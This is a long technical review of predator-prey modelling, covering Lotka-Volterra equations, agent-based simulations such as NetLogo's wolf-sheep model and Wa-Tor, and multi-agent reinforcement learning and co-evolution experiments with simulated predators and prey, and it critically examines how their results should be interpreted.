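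These models are still useful for questions that don't depend on exact values. Wang and colleagues repeated their simulations with two other formulas for fear and found the same kinds of behaviour, so the claim that strong fear can stop cycles doesn't depend on one arbitrary formula. The result about mistaken switching holds for any pair of forms at equilibrium, whatever their growth rates. Experimenters can also use models to decide what to measure. The stability condition for frightened prey depends on the number of predators at equilibrium, which a playback experiment can't measure, so a proper test would need live predators that can starve.

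## Simulating individuals instead of totals

The Lotka-Volterra equations approximate an agent-based model, which follows each animal separately. The approximation's errors affect both the predicted population cycles and risk of extinction.

### One time step with wolves and sheep

A standard example is *Wolf Sheep Predation*, which Uri Wilensky wrote in 1997 as a teaching tool. It comes with NetLogo, a programming environment for simulations. In *Thinking like a Wolf, a Sheep or a Firefly*, Wilensky and Reisman argue that biology lessons usually treat individuals and populations separately, although the links between them explain the most.

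The animals live on a grid of squares. EduTech Wiki's *NetLogo Wolf Sheep Predation model* prints the code, which runs each time step in the same order, starting with the sheep. Each sheep turns by a random angle of less than 50 degrees and takes one step forward. In the version with grass, it then loses one unit of energy, eats the grass on its square if there is any, and dies if its energy is below zero. A surviving sheep has a fixed chance of producing a lamb, which takes half its parent's energy.

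Each wolf then moves, loses a unit of energy and eats one sheep if there are any on its square. It dies if its energy is below zero, and otherwise may give birth. Because wolves eat before the program checks their energy, a wolf with no energy left survives if it lands on a square with a sheep. Finally, for each bare square, the program counts down to when the grass regrows.

These wolves wander as randomly as the sheep and meet them by accident, without chasing them. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, eating prey immediately produces new predators. In this model, it gives the wolf stored energy, so a well-fed wolf can keep breeding for a while after the sheep run out, much as Gause's *Didinium* kept dividing when hungry.

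In the version without grass, sheep never starve and nothing limits the flock. EduTech Wiki describes one run that had 180,000 sheep and 3,600 wolves after 450 steps. A wolf eats at most one sheep per step, so the wolves could kill no more than 2 per cent of the flock in one step. They multiplied to more than 100,000, ate every sheep, and had all starved by step 775. The equations for such animals also give growing swings, but the populations never reach zero.

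Limited grass acts as a carrying capacity, because sheep begin to starve when they eat it faster than it regrows. With grass, the populations usually cycle and persist, and in EduTech Wiki's run both species were still alive after 4,500 steps. NetLogo describes this version as the closer match to the Lotka-Volterra model. Its cycles do match more closely, but its rules differ because the Lotka-Volterra model has no carrying capacity for prey.

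Simulations of individual predators and prey are older than NetLogo. Dewdney (1984), in *Sharks and fish wage an ecological war on the toroidal planet Wa-Tor*, described a sea made of a grid of squares whose opposite edges join. A fish moves to a random free square next to it and breeds when it reaches a set age. A shark moves onto a neighbouring fish, if there is one, and eats it. It dies after a set number of steps without food. Dewdney and a colleague, David Wiseman, first gave the two species similar breeding times, and the populations crashed after three cycles at most. Dewdney then put 200 fish and 20 sharks in a sea of 32 by 14 squares and let the fish breed every 3 steps and the sharks every 10. The populations were still cycling the next day. This was a single run, and Dewdney asked readers whether any general rule could predict which settings would let the populations last.

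### From individual rules to equations

Suppose X prey and Y predators live in an area of S square kilometres. In a very short time dt, each prey animal breeds with probability r dt and each predator dies with probability m dt. Each predator catches any given prey animal with probability (a/S) dt, which decreases as the area grows because the two are less likely to meet. Each kill produces a new predator with probability e.

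There are X Y possible pairs of predator and prey, so the average change in the number of prey is

(r X − (a/S) X Y) dt

Dividing by S and dt turns the numbers into densities and gives dx/dt = r x − a x y, the Lotka-Volterra prey equation. The same steps for the predators give dy/dt = e a x y − m y. *Stochastic population dynamics in spatially extended predator-prey systems* (Dobramysl, Mobilia and colleagues, 2017) starts from the same rules, except that every kill produces a predator.

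The derivation assumes that the animals mix thoroughly, so that every predator is equally likely to meet every prey animal. If one field of one square kilometre holds 20 prey and another of the same size holds 20 predators, the average density of each species is 10 per square kilometre. The equations in the running example then predict 10 kills per square kilometre per unit of time, but there are none because no predator is near any prey.

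It also assumes populations large enough that the actual numbers of births, deaths and kills stay close to the average. At 10 prey and 10 predators per square kilometre, the equations predict one kill per square kilometre in a tenth of a time unit. A reserve of one square kilometre has a 37 per cent chance of no kills in that time. In 1,000 square kilometres, the average is 1,000 kills, and the actual number is usually within about 3 per cent of it.

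According to *Agent-based Monte Carlo simulations for reaction-diffusion models, population dynamics, and epidemic spreading* (Swailem, Dobramysl and colleagues, 2025), equations of this kind are often a severe approximation and break down near extinction, where it matters that animals come in whole numbers. A comparison in *Resolving discrepancies between deterministic population models and individual-based simulations* supports this. The equations reproduced an individual-based predator-prey simulation only with added random noise and a minimum density below which the population dropped to zero. Once the simulation had as little randomness as possible, the equations matched it without either correction.

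### Cycles that chance keeps going

The Lotka-Volterra equations predict that any cycles die away if the prey have a carrying capacity. McKane and Newman, in *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity*, simulated individual animals under this condition and found that the cycles continued. Their model has 3,200 sites, each of which holds a predator, a prey animal or nothing. The program repeatedly picks sites at random and lets the animals there breed, die or eat. Prey can breed only into empty sites, which gives them a carrying capacity. The sites have no positions, so the animals mix perfectly.

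The average of 500 runs followed the equations almost exactly, oscillating for a while and then levelling off. Individual runs kept cycling, but their peaks came at different times, so the cycles cancelled out in the average.

Random births and deaths disturb the populations at all frequencies. After a disturbance, the populations overshoot and swing back at a frequency of their own, so they respond most strongly to disturbances near that frequency. Similarly, a child's swing pushed at random moments still goes back and forth at its own pace. McKane and Newman derived a formula for how strongly the populations oscillate at each frequency, and it agreed closely with the simulations.

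The effect can be large. In the running example with K = 40 and predators that never get full, the equilibrium is 10 prey and 7.5 predators per square kilometre, so an area of 100 square kilometres holds about 1,000 prey. If the animals lived and died independently, chance would typically move that number by about 3 per cent, but McKane and Newman's method gives 8 to 9 per cent. For an area a hundred times larger, the method gives less than 1 per cent.

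*Efficient ensemble stochastic algorithms for agent-based models with spatial predator-prey dynamics* (2021) suggests that this mechanism might explain the long-lasting rotifer cycles that Blasius and colleagues reported. The mechanism is probably not the main cause, since laboratory vessels hold many thousands of rotifers, and the cycles start and stop near the Hopf thresholds that the equations predict.

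### How long small populations last

In a finite, well-mixed population with these rules, extinction is certain. A long enough run of chance deaths eventually occurs, and no rule brings back a species that has died out. How long this takes depends on whether anything pushes the populations back after a disturbance. In the Lotka-Volterra model nothing does, so chance births and deaths shift the populations from loop to loop until one species dies out.

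In *Extinction in Lotka-Volterra model*, Parker and Kamenev (2009) ran 100,000 simulations that each started with 100 predators and 100 prey. Few runs ended in extinction early on, but after that about 63 per cent of the remaining runs did so in each period of eight small cycles. Doubling both populations roughly doubles the survival time.

If one species is clearly more numerous than the other, the survival time is proportional to

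N_s^(3/2)/N_d^(1/2)

where N_s is the equilibrium number of the scarcer species and N_d that of the commoner one. A hundred foxes among 400 rabbits therefore last about eight cycles, but a hundred foxes among 1,600 rabbits last only about four. This is less strange than it looks. In the model, rabbits outnumber foxes at equilibrium only if foxes die quickly compared with how fast rabbits breed, and such foxes swing through a wider range in every cycle.

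If a model has a stable equilibrium or a limit cycle, its populations recover from small disturbances, and the time to extinction grows exponentially with population size instead of in proportion to it. This is one reason the populations in the NetLogo model survive much longer with grass than without it.

### Animals that meet only their neighbours

In a spatial simulation, each animal meets only those nearby. Dobramysl and colleagues review simulations of the Lotka-Volterra rules on grids of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares. Predators find a cluster of prey, eat inward from its edge and almost wipe it out. They then starve, and the few remaining prey start new clusters. Different parts of the grid boom and crash at different times, so in a large grid the totals settle to a nearly steady level. Until then, they oscillate about half as often as the equations predict. If the animals swap places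 quickly enough to mix, the simulation behaves like the equations again.

Dewdney's experience with Wa-Tor seems to contradict this, since a crash became more likely the more tightly the fish or sharks clustered. The size of the sea probably explains the difference. His sea had 448 squares, room for only a few schools, and sharks that had finished one school often starved before they found another. A grid of a million squares almost always has survivors somewhere. Parker and Kamenev point out that even two connected sites can greatly delay extinction.

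Dobramysl and colleagues describe a 1950s experiment that shows the same effect in living animals. The entomologist Carl Huffaker laid out a grid of oranges and rubber balls, with the oranges as homes for a plant-eating mite and a second mite that hunted it. The patchy layout and the mites' movement between oranges helped the two species coexist, and their numbers rose and fell in cycles.

### Tuning a simulation until it cycles

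The wolves and sharks in these models follow fixed rules of movement. In *Tuning Agent-Based Predator-Prey Models Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, Mandl, Chaturvedi and van Gerven (2026) instead gave each animal a neural network to steer it, and asked whether they could adjust the rest of the simulation until the populations cycled.

The sheep and wolves move around a square arena. Each animal senses its surroundings along 13 rays, each giving the distance to the nearest animal in that direction and whether it is a sheep or a wolf. It also senses its own energy, speed and heading. These signals go into a small recurrent network, whose internal state carries over from moment to moment, giving the animal a short memory. The network sets the animal's speed and how sharply it turns.

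Sheep gain energy while they stand on a circular patch of grass, which never runs out. A wolf takes a fixed share of the energy of the nearest sheep within reach, and several wolves can feed on the same sheep. Both species lose energy at a constant rate. An animal dies if its energy stays too low for a set time, so a sheep can survive a bite if it recovers soon enough. An animal reproduces if its energy stays high for long enough, and splits its energy with its young, which inherit its network. The software can hold at most 400 animals of each species, and births stop at that limit.

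Mandl and colleagues evolved the networks instead of training them with rewards. The search method, CMA-ES, draws a batch of candidate networks, scores each by how much energy its animal gains, and draws the next batch from around the best ones. Each species evolved against opponents with random networks, to keep it from specialising against one kind of enemy, so the sheep never faced skilled wolves during evolution.

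The team then froze the networks and used the same method to tune twelve ecological parameters. These were the energy sheep get from grass, the share of a sheep's energy that a wolf takes, the energy each species uses, and the energy levels and waiting times for birth and death in each species. The search tried 16 combinations in each of 150 rounds. Each combination was simulated once for 6,000 steps, starting with 150 sheep and 80 wolves.

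A loss function scored each run, with lower scores for population curves that looked more like Lotka-Volterra cycles. It rewarded wolf numbers that followed sheep numbers with a 600-step delay, wolves that increased when sheep were plentiful, and sheep that declined when wolves were plentiful. It penalised populations that came close to extinction or the 400-animal ceiling, swings that were too small or too few, and averages that drifted over the run, with the heaviest penalties for near-extinction and reaching the ceiling.

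With randomly chosen parameters, neither animals with evolved networks nor those with random networks sustained coupled population cycles. After tuning, both did in runs of 15,000 steps. Random networks produced smoother, more regular cycles, but these came close to the population ceiling. Evolved networks produced noisier cycles that stayed within bounds, and their loss fell faster and further on average over four random seeds.

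The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolved behaviour. Sheep that move at random would rarely stay on a small patch of grass, so Mandl and colleagues spread the grass over the whole arena for them. This steady food supply may have smoothed the cycles as much as the random networks did. The ceiling may also have shaped the cycles, because it stops births as a crowded habitat would.

Evolution did affect where the animals went. The evolved wolves gathered in and around the grass, where sheep were densest, while the sheep spread out more widely. This pattern appeared before the team tuned the ecological parameters, so the loss function used for tuning did not create it. Mandl and colleagues think tuning mainly balanced food, births and deaths so that the pattern could last.

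They caution that their simulation does not discover Lotka-Volterra dynamics by itself, and that more than one set of individual rules can produce the same population curves. They also acknowledge designing the loss function by hand. The lag between the sheep and wolf populations, which would count as evidence of predation in field data, was part of the target in their simulation.

A predator-prey cycle is therefore weak evidence about what learning agents have learned. The cycle may come from the birth, death and feeding parameters, which researchers often adjust until the populations survive. Researchers can check this by running the same settings with agents that act at random. If those populations cycle too, as they did here and as NetLogo's wandering wolves do, the cycles don't depend on learned behaviour. Varying the parameters also helps, because cycles that appear only in a narrow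 range may reflect the tuning more than the agents' behaviour.

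## How artificial predators and prey learn

Mandl and colleagues evolved sheep and wolves whose networks did not change during their lifetimes. In most simulations with learned behaviour, the animals also change their policies during their lifetimes, by reinforcement learning.

### What an agent observes and does

An agent usually observes only its surroundings. In *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Precup and Perkins, 2026), each predator sees the 11 by 11 squares around it. *Aquarium* (Kölle, Erpelding and colleagues, 2024) describes software in which simulated fish flee from sharks. Each agent receives the type, position, distance, heading and speed of its nearest neighbours, up to a set number. When there are fewer neighbours, zeros fill the empty places because a neural network needs an input of constant length. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*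 (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025), each animal has 18 touch sensors around its body and 32 distance sensors covering the 120 degrees in front of it, so prey can't see a predator coming from behind.

On a grid, an agent can typically move in one of four directions or stay put. In continuous space, agents have finer control over their movement. For example, agents in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) set their acceleration and turning rate at each moment.

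An agent can't learn to react to something it doesn't observe. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif and Atif (2026) trained two predators and two prey on small grids. In some settings the agents had limited stamina, which they used up by moving and recovered by resting. Their observations didn't include stamina, so they couldn't tell when they were about to run out.

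### Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each action in each situation. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each step, the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, u′) − Q(s, u)]

Here s is the situation, u the action, R the reward, and s′ the situation that follows. The term max Q(s′, u′) is the highest entry for s′. The learning rate α sets how much each update changes the entry, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

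Suppose a predator's entry for stepping left is 2. It steps left, gets a reward of 5, and reaches a square where its best action has an entry of 4. With a discount of 0.9, the step was worth 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6, which is 6.6 more than the entry. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry rises by a tenth of that difference, to 2.66. If the same thing keeps happening, the entry climbs towards 8.6.

The next situation's value lets an agent learn a whole chase. Once the square beside a prey animal has a high value, any move that leads to that square gains value too, and credit for the kill gradually spreads back along the approach. Wu, Li and Yu (2026), in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, leave this term out in a simulation without predators, so their agents learn only each action's immediate reward. Without it, the entry in the example would rise only to 2.3.

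The term should also drop out when a catch ends the simulation, since no further reward can follow. Atif and Atif report that their program keeps the term after the final capture, an error that affects all the methods they compare.

The discount factor determines how far ahead an agent can learn to plan. At 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a per cent of its full value, and at 0.99 it counts for about 60 per cent. A predator trained with the lower factor has almost no reason to spare prey so that there will be more to eat later.

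An agent that always took the action with the highest entry might never discover a better one, so it must sometimes act at random. Atif and Atif started their agents with entirely random moves, then multiplied the share of random moves by 0.99 every 100 episodes until it reached a floor of 10 per cent, after about 23,000 of the 200,000 episodes. Each episode was one run from a fresh start to a fixed end.

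Tables grow quickly with grid size. Four animals have about 280,000 possible arrangements on the 5 by 5 grid and 11.3 million on the 8 by 8 grid. On the larger grid, the agents reached only about half of these arrangements, many of them only once. In more than half of their visits, they had never tried the action with the highest value in their table there. Entries start at zero and most rewards in this task are negative, so an untried action looks better than a familiar one.

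### Policy-gradient methods

For larger problems, a neural network replaces the table. It takes the observation as input and can respond sensibly to new situations that resemble earlier ones. In policy-gradient methods, the network outputs a probability for each action. The agent acts for a while, and the learning procedure then makes the actions that worked out well more likely and the others less likely. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a team, in which the update for each action is proportional to the long-run reward that follows it.

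Long-run reward depends on luck as well as skill. If a shark turns left just as a fish happens to swim into it, the reward is little evidence that turning left was a good move. Most methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward the agent should expect, and score each action by how much the actual reward exceeded that prediction.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a limit on how much the policy can change at once. Kölle and colleagues set this limit at 10 per cent. If a fish chose to swim north with probability 0.30 and did well, there is no benefit in raising that probability beyond 0.33 until the procedure collects fresh experience. PPO is the usual choice in these simulations because it keeps one lucky batch of catches from overturning the policy.

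### Evolution and inherited rewards

Evolutionary search does not assign credit to individual actions, such as a turn or a burst of speed. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, evolved wheeled robots in simulation, each with a network whose connection strengths formed a list of genes. An offspring was a copy of its parent with 2 per cent of the genes replaced by random numbers, and it took the parent's place if it scored at least as well over whole chases.

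Evolution and learning can also work together. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea to a 1991 algorithm in which each agent was born with two networks, one for acting and one for evaluating what happened. Evolution determined what the agent found rewarding by shaping the evaluating network. That network stayed fixed for life and guided changes in the acting network, so the agent learned how to get those rewards.

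Kanagawa and Doya simulate predators and prey whose rewards evolve. Each animal has four numbers, positive or negative, that set how rewarding it is to eat, move, see prey and see predators. It inherits these numbers from its parent with small random changes, but its network starts out random and it has to learn all its behaviour with PPO. Animals with useful rewards eat more, live longer and leave more young, so the rewards evolve without anyone scoring the animals. Inherited rewards matter most for danger, because an animal can't learn from being eaten, but an inherited dislike of seeing predators can teach it to keep away.

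The prey evolve much faster than the predators. Prey need 20 to 30 units of energy to breed, while predators need 240 to 260. A kill usually yields only 6 to 10 units, so a predator has to make at least two dozen kills to breed. Over 10.24 million steps, the prey went through about 500 generations and the predators only about 50. The predators' rewards are therefore probably less settled than the prey's at the end of a run.

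Parents can also pass on what they have learned. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, offspring start with a table that includes part of the parent's lifetime learning. With 512 learning updates, the population filled at least 95 per cent of a 32 by 32 grid in all 20 runs, after an average of 2,290 rounds. When the team instead changed the parents' tables by the same amount in the same situations but in random directions, 18 runs succeeded, after an average of 7,160 rounds (counting each failed run as 20,000). Inheriting learned changes therefore saved time. When the team scattered the random changes across the whole table, at most 2 of 20 runs succeeded, so using only this cruder comparison would have made inheritance seem almost essential.

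### The pursuit benchmark and ecological simulations

Researchers use "predator-prey" for two kinds of simulation. They use the pursuit benchmark, in which a fixed team of predators chases prey that usually follow a script, to compare learning algorithms. They use ecological simulations, in which births and deaths change the numbers of predators and prey, to study the populations and the behaviour that develops in them.

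POSGGym credits the benchmark to a 1993 paper by Ming Tan. Its ready-made version, *Predator Prey*, offers grids from 5 by 5 to 20 by 20 for two to eight agents. Researchers still test new algorithms on the benchmark, with varying rules. *SLICR* (2026) has three predators and one prey animal in an arena with two obstacles, for 50 steps. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar arena but rewards the three predators only if at least two touch the prey at once. Dai and colleagues put 20 predators and 10 prey on an 8 by 8 grid, where a single predator can make a catch. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, because an algorithm that does well where one predator is enough may fail where two have to arrive together.

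Even within one version, a programming detail can determine the ranking. Atif and Atif compared independent Q-learning, in which each agent has its own table, with central Q-learning, in which a team shares one table covering all 25 combinations of its two members' actions. The shared table made both predators and prey worse on both grids, although it might be expected to help predators coordinate. It clearly helped in one case, with faster prey, unlimited stamina and the small grid, where having both predators take the best combination instead of choosing separately cut the time to make two captures from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the larger grid, this slowed them down.

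The comparison between independent and central learning depended on how agents chose between actions with equal estimated values. In the usual code, independent learners take the first action on the list, a move to the right, while central learners pick at random. With that code, on the 8 by 8 grid, episodes were shorter when both sides used independent learning than when they used central learning in five of six settings. When both methods picked at random, central learning gave the shorter episodes in five of six. The agents had learned something in both cases, since they beat random opponents, but so many actions were still untried that ties decided most moves.

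Sharma and colleagues' simulation lies between the benchmark and an ecological model. The prey move by a fixed random rule and avoid stepping within a predator's reach, and two predators have to be in range to catch one. Each predator can also create another predator, up to a maximum of ten. If the predators split a reward of 5 per catch, and each newcomer brings a penalty of 10 plus a small running penalty, a newcomer raises the team's total reward only if the team catches at least three more prey. An algorithm called VDN, which trains the sum of the agents' values on the team's total reward, settled on about six predators. If every predator instead gets the full 5 for every catch, a newcomer adds to the total even if it stands still. With this reward, VDN grew the team to the maximum despite a penalty of 50 per newcomer. No predator dies in this simulation, so it can show how a reward affects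 team size but not how a population starves after overhunting.

The benchmark runs in fixed episodes, which makes scores easy to compare. Kölle and colleagues also used fixed episodes in their first experiments, where a captured fish reappeared at once in a random place. This kept the number of fish constant for 3,000 steps, so a shark could hunt without depleting its prey. In a continuous simulation, a predator that eats too much reduces its own future food supply, which can lead to extinction. *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem* (2020) avoids this by adding one predator and one prey animal at every step, so it can't be used to study extinction. Kanagawa and Doya left out a run in which the predators died out and analysed it separately, so their main results describe ecologies that survived.

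### Choosing the reward

The simplest reward for a predator is one given for each capture. Kölle and colleagues' sharks receive only this reward, and sharks close to a catch split it equally. But an untrained predator rarely catches anything, so it has little to learn from.

Reward shaping gives a predator earlier feedback by rewarding intermediate steps, such as getting closer to prey. A reward for being near prey could teach the predator to follow it forever without catching it. Atif and Atif instead reward changes in distance, using a formula that gives no advantage to moving closer and then back again. With their discount of 0.9, a predator three squares from its prey earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 by moving one square closer, and 0.3 by staying at the same distance. If it moves closer and then back, its discounted total is 0.57, the same as for staying three squares away for two steps.

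Even this careful kind of shaping affected the results. In the experiments where both species moved at the same speed, independent and central learning differed by up to almost 11 steps with shaping, but by at most 1.4 without it. Such shaping provably doesn't change which outcomes are best, but it can change which outcome a group of learners reaches.

Kölle and colleagues' prey receive a reward for each step they survive and a penalty when they are caught. These signals teach evasion directly, so evasion itself isn't emergent, but a particular way of evading, such as swimming in a group, could be.

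*Rewards in PredPreyGrass MARL*, which documents a grid simulation of predators, prey and grass, argues that rewards should be as sparse as possible because any reward brings in the designer's bias. Agents in the basic version get a reward only when they reproduce, and the page reports that predators still learn to chase and prey to flee. This is better evidence of emergence than chasing that was rewarded directly. But agents can reproduce only after eating enough, so the designer has still given them an incentive to eat, through the rules of the simulation instead of the reward. Learning is probably also slower, since an agent has to eat enough by chance to reproduce before it gets any reward.

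Agents can also be rewarded for having living relatives. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding each agent at every step for living agents that share its genes. The paper also describes an alternative that gives only the change in this reward from one step to the next, so an agent is rewarded for a birth once instead of for as long as the offspring lives.

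### One shared network or many

Kölle and colleagues trained six fish to escape one shark that followed a fixed chasing rule. In one experiment each fish had its own network, and in the other all six shared one. Training lasted 4,000 episodes of 3,000 steps each, with five random seeds. The shared network learned from the experience of all six fish, and its fish were caught less often than those trained separately.

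Neither version learned to escape well. The separately trained fish were each caught about five times per episode, while fish following a simple rule of turning directly away from the shark were caught less than once. The shared network also did worse than the rule, and in a recorded episode its fish all swam in the same direction. A simple hand-written rule is therefore a harder test of learned behaviour than random movement, which is not enough on its own.

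If a whole species shares one network, a newborn immediately behaves like an experienced adult. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, where every animal has its own network, a newborn has to learn to find food before its energy runs out. A shared network takes less compute to train but leaves out this early risk of starvation.

### Why learning together is hard

A learner facing an opponent whose behaviour never changes has a fixed problem. In *Smart walkers in discrete space*, Peri, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) place two walkers on a line of cells and train one while the other moves at random. In a given position, the same move leads to the same chances of meeting throughout training, so what the learner finds out early still holds later.

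In co-learning, predators and prey learn at the same time, so neither learns against an opponent with fixed behaviour. If prey run in straight lines, a predator learns to head them off. Once the prey learn to turn back, the values in the predator's table or network are out of date. Prey face the same problem when predators change their behaviour.

Learning curves are hard to interpret when both sides are learning. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a pursuer and an evader together, the two sides' returns repeatedly rise and fall before levelling off. The paper suggests that they are approaching a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. But Simione and Nolfi point out that steady scores can mean either that neither side is improving or that both are improving equally fast. Steady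 scores can also hide weaknesses. Learning had levelled off in most of Atif and Atif's experiments, but the predators and prey on the small grid with unlimited stamina were not at an equilibrium. When Atif and Atif froze those predators and trained new prey against them, the new prey survived 10.7 to 47.3 steps longer than the old ones.

Predators and prey may also cycle through the same strategies. Simione and Nolfi give an example with four. Predators use strategy A, which beats the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, which beats A, so the predators switch to D, which beats C. But B beats D, so the prey return to B and the predators to A. Each change improves performance against the current opponent, which Simione and Nolfi call local progress, but the cycle produces no global progress, meaning improvement against all possible opponents.

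*A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes a 1998 study in which Nolfi and Floreano evolved robot predators against robot prey. Predators scored 1 for a catch and 0 otherwise, and prey scored the opposite. The populations could cycle between strategies instead of steadily improving. Simione and Nolfi later evolved 80 predators and 80 prey for 150,000 generations in each of five runs. With ordinary co-evolution, the last generation did no better than its ancestors against the final opponents.

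Their own method did much better. The two sides took turns evolving, each against ten contrasting opponents that stayed fixed. After each turn, the program tested the evolved robots against all 80 opponents and discarded those that had improved only against the ten they had trained against. Predators from the last generation scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 but only about 0.25 against prey of their own generation, so the prey had improved as well. The experiment was designed to test the filtering, and it doesn't show how much taking turns contributed.

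An alternative is to train agents against past opponents as well as current ones. Simione and Nolfi report that robots evolved against a full archive of ancestors became good at beating the archive but did worse than robots evolved without one. *IB-RL* (2026), a method for training two dialogue agents against each other, mixes a limited pool of past versions with the current opponent and updates the two sides at different rates. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four methods on predator and prey robots. All four eventually made global progress, so circling is a common risk of co-learning but not an inevitable one. The methods differed widely in how fast they progressed and how often they regressed.

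### Available software

Kölle and colleagues wrote Aquarium because researchers kept building their own predator-prey simulations, which takes time and makes results hard to compare. Aquarium works with PettingZoo, a common interface that lets existing learning programs run without changes. *PredPreyGrass* (HBP1969, 2026), whose version 1.0.0 was released in May 2026, is closer to an ecological model.

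| | Aquarium | PredPreyGrass |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Continuous plane with joined edges | Closed grid |
| Food for prey | None described | Grass that regrows |
| Births | Prey, after surviving a set time | Both species, above an energy threshold |
| Starvation | Predators, after a set time without a catch | Both species, when energy runs out |
| Basic reward | Captures for predators, survival for prey | Reproduction only |

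Aquarium lets the user set each species' speed, field of view and number of visible neighbours. Every agent sees all the others by default, so a researcher who wants realistic ambushes has to restrict the view first. The software had no built-in measures of flocking when Kölle and colleagues published it.

PredPreyGrass trains one policy for predators and another for prey. *Predator, Prey, Grass project* acknowledges that letting a predator gain all the energy of the prey it eats is an unrealistic simplification, since in nature only about 10 per cent usually passes up the food chain. An older description of the software, *PredPreyGrass*, reports that the populations follow a Lotka-Volterra pattern after training but not when the agents move at random.

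## What learning does to population cycles

The classical equations give a rough idea of what learning should do. The attack rate a rises when predators learn to hunt better and falls when prey learn to escape. With the usual parameters, populations in the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model settle to a steady balance at K = 40, because they cycle only above the Hopf threshold of K = 60. If the predators learn to double the attack rate, the threshold falls to 30 and the same populations start to cycle. If the prey instead learn to halve the attack rate, the threshold rises to 120. Populations that were cycling at K = 100 then settle down, with 24 predators per square kilometre at equilibrium instead of 16. But the predators now need 40 prey per square kilometre to maintain their numbers, and they die out in habitats that can't support that many.

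The equations therefore suggest that skilled predators make populations less stable, and that skilled prey either steady them or starve the predators. Some researchers who simulated learning animals concluded nearly the opposite. They could be right, because learning can do more than change one parameter. Trained animals may also group together, spread out or behave differently when food is scarce, all of which affect stability.

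### Learning predators and random prey

Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2021, when training large populations of agents was new. *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) scattered 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey over a map of 1,000 by 1,000 squares. The predators learned by deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, while the prey moved at random. Predators could catch prey only as a group, and the group shared the meal. Predators that ate nothing lost health until they starved. The million agents in the title belong to a separate experiment on group hunting, in which the number of predators was fixed.

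The team ran the simulation with prey birth rates of 0.006 and 0.01 per step. At both rates, the two populations rose and fell repeatedly, with the predators trailing the prey by about a quarter of a cycle. Yang and colleagues describe the crest of one population as lining up with the trough of the other, but that would be a lag of half a cycle. The cycles also persisted when the team added a second prey species that a lone predator could catch.

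Yang and colleagues fitted the Lotka-Volterra equations to both runs. The fitted birth rates, 0.0067 and 0.0086, are within 15 per cent of the true ones, but the other parameters are harder to reconcile with the simulation. Faster breeding by the prey should change only r, yet the fitted number of new predators per prey eaten rose from 1.6 to 2.7. At the fitted death rate of 0.001 per step, nine in ten predators would survive 100 steps without food. In the simulation, a predator starts with only enough health for 100 steps, though it can store more by eating. The simulated populations follow curves similar to those of the equations, but probably for different reasons.

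Yang and colleagues concluded that learning was the key to the cycles because, when they switched it off, the predators died out and the prey multiplied without limit. They had trained these predators at the lower birth rate, then moved them to the higher one and stopped them from adapting. Prey soon filled the empty squares, leaving the predators too little room to form hunting groups, so the predators starved even though prey was plentiful.

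The result shows that a fixed policy can fail when conditions change. To show that learning causes the cycles, Yang and colleagues would also have needed to test predators that moved at random, and trained predators with fixed policies in their original setting. In NetLogo's wolf-sheep model, the populations cycle without any learning. The team mentions no repeated runs, so it may have run the simulation only once at each of the two birth rates.

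### One species learning at a time

Wang, Cheng and Wang (2019), in *Deep-Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Evolution in a Predator–Prey System*, compared cases in which predators, prey or both learned. They placed 500 predators and 2,000 prey on a 100 by 100 grid and ran each case once for 20,000 steps. Predators reproduced with probability 0.8 after each catch, and prey with probability 0.1 each time they moved to an empty square. Each animal saw the 9 by 9 block of squares around it.

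| Who learned | Average predators | Average prey |
|---|---|---|
| Neither species | 881 | 1,655 |
| Predators only | 934 | 1,849 |
| Prey only | 813 | 1,760 |
| Both | 730 | 1,732 |
| Both, prey starting 500 steps late | 825 | 1,944 |
| Both, predators starting 500 steps late | 565 (died out) | 3,617 |
| Both, prey training half as often | 532 (died out) | 3,790 |
| Both, predators training half as often | 819 | 1,922 |

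When only the predators learned, both populations were larger than when neither species did. This is surprising because in the equations better hunters leave fewer prey. The reward may explain the result. A predator earned 20 points for each prey animal on a neighbouring square, 10 for each one two squares away and 1 for each one farther off, but nothing for a catch. Predators could therefore score well by staying near live prey, and may have hunted less destructively than predators rewarded for kills.

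Wang and colleagues also ran a fresh simulation in which animals moved randomly for 1,500 steps before the trained ones took over. Trained predators raised both populations and steadied them. Trained prey set off swings that repeatedly brought predators to low numbers before the populations settled again. These swings are the team's main evidence that learning by prey is destabilising, but the sudden change in behaviour may have caused them, as any abrupt disturbance can. During training, when the prey's behaviour changed gradually, prey numbers fluctuated less when only the prey learned than when only the predators did.

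The extinctions are even harder to interpret, because neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in learning predicts them consistently. The predators died out when they started learning 500 steps after the prey, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the predators having fallen behind. The predators also died out when they trained twice as often as the prey. Wang and colleagues explain that the predators finished learning first and the prey then adapted to their fixed strategy. Yet the predators survived when they started early, and also when they trained half as often as the prey.

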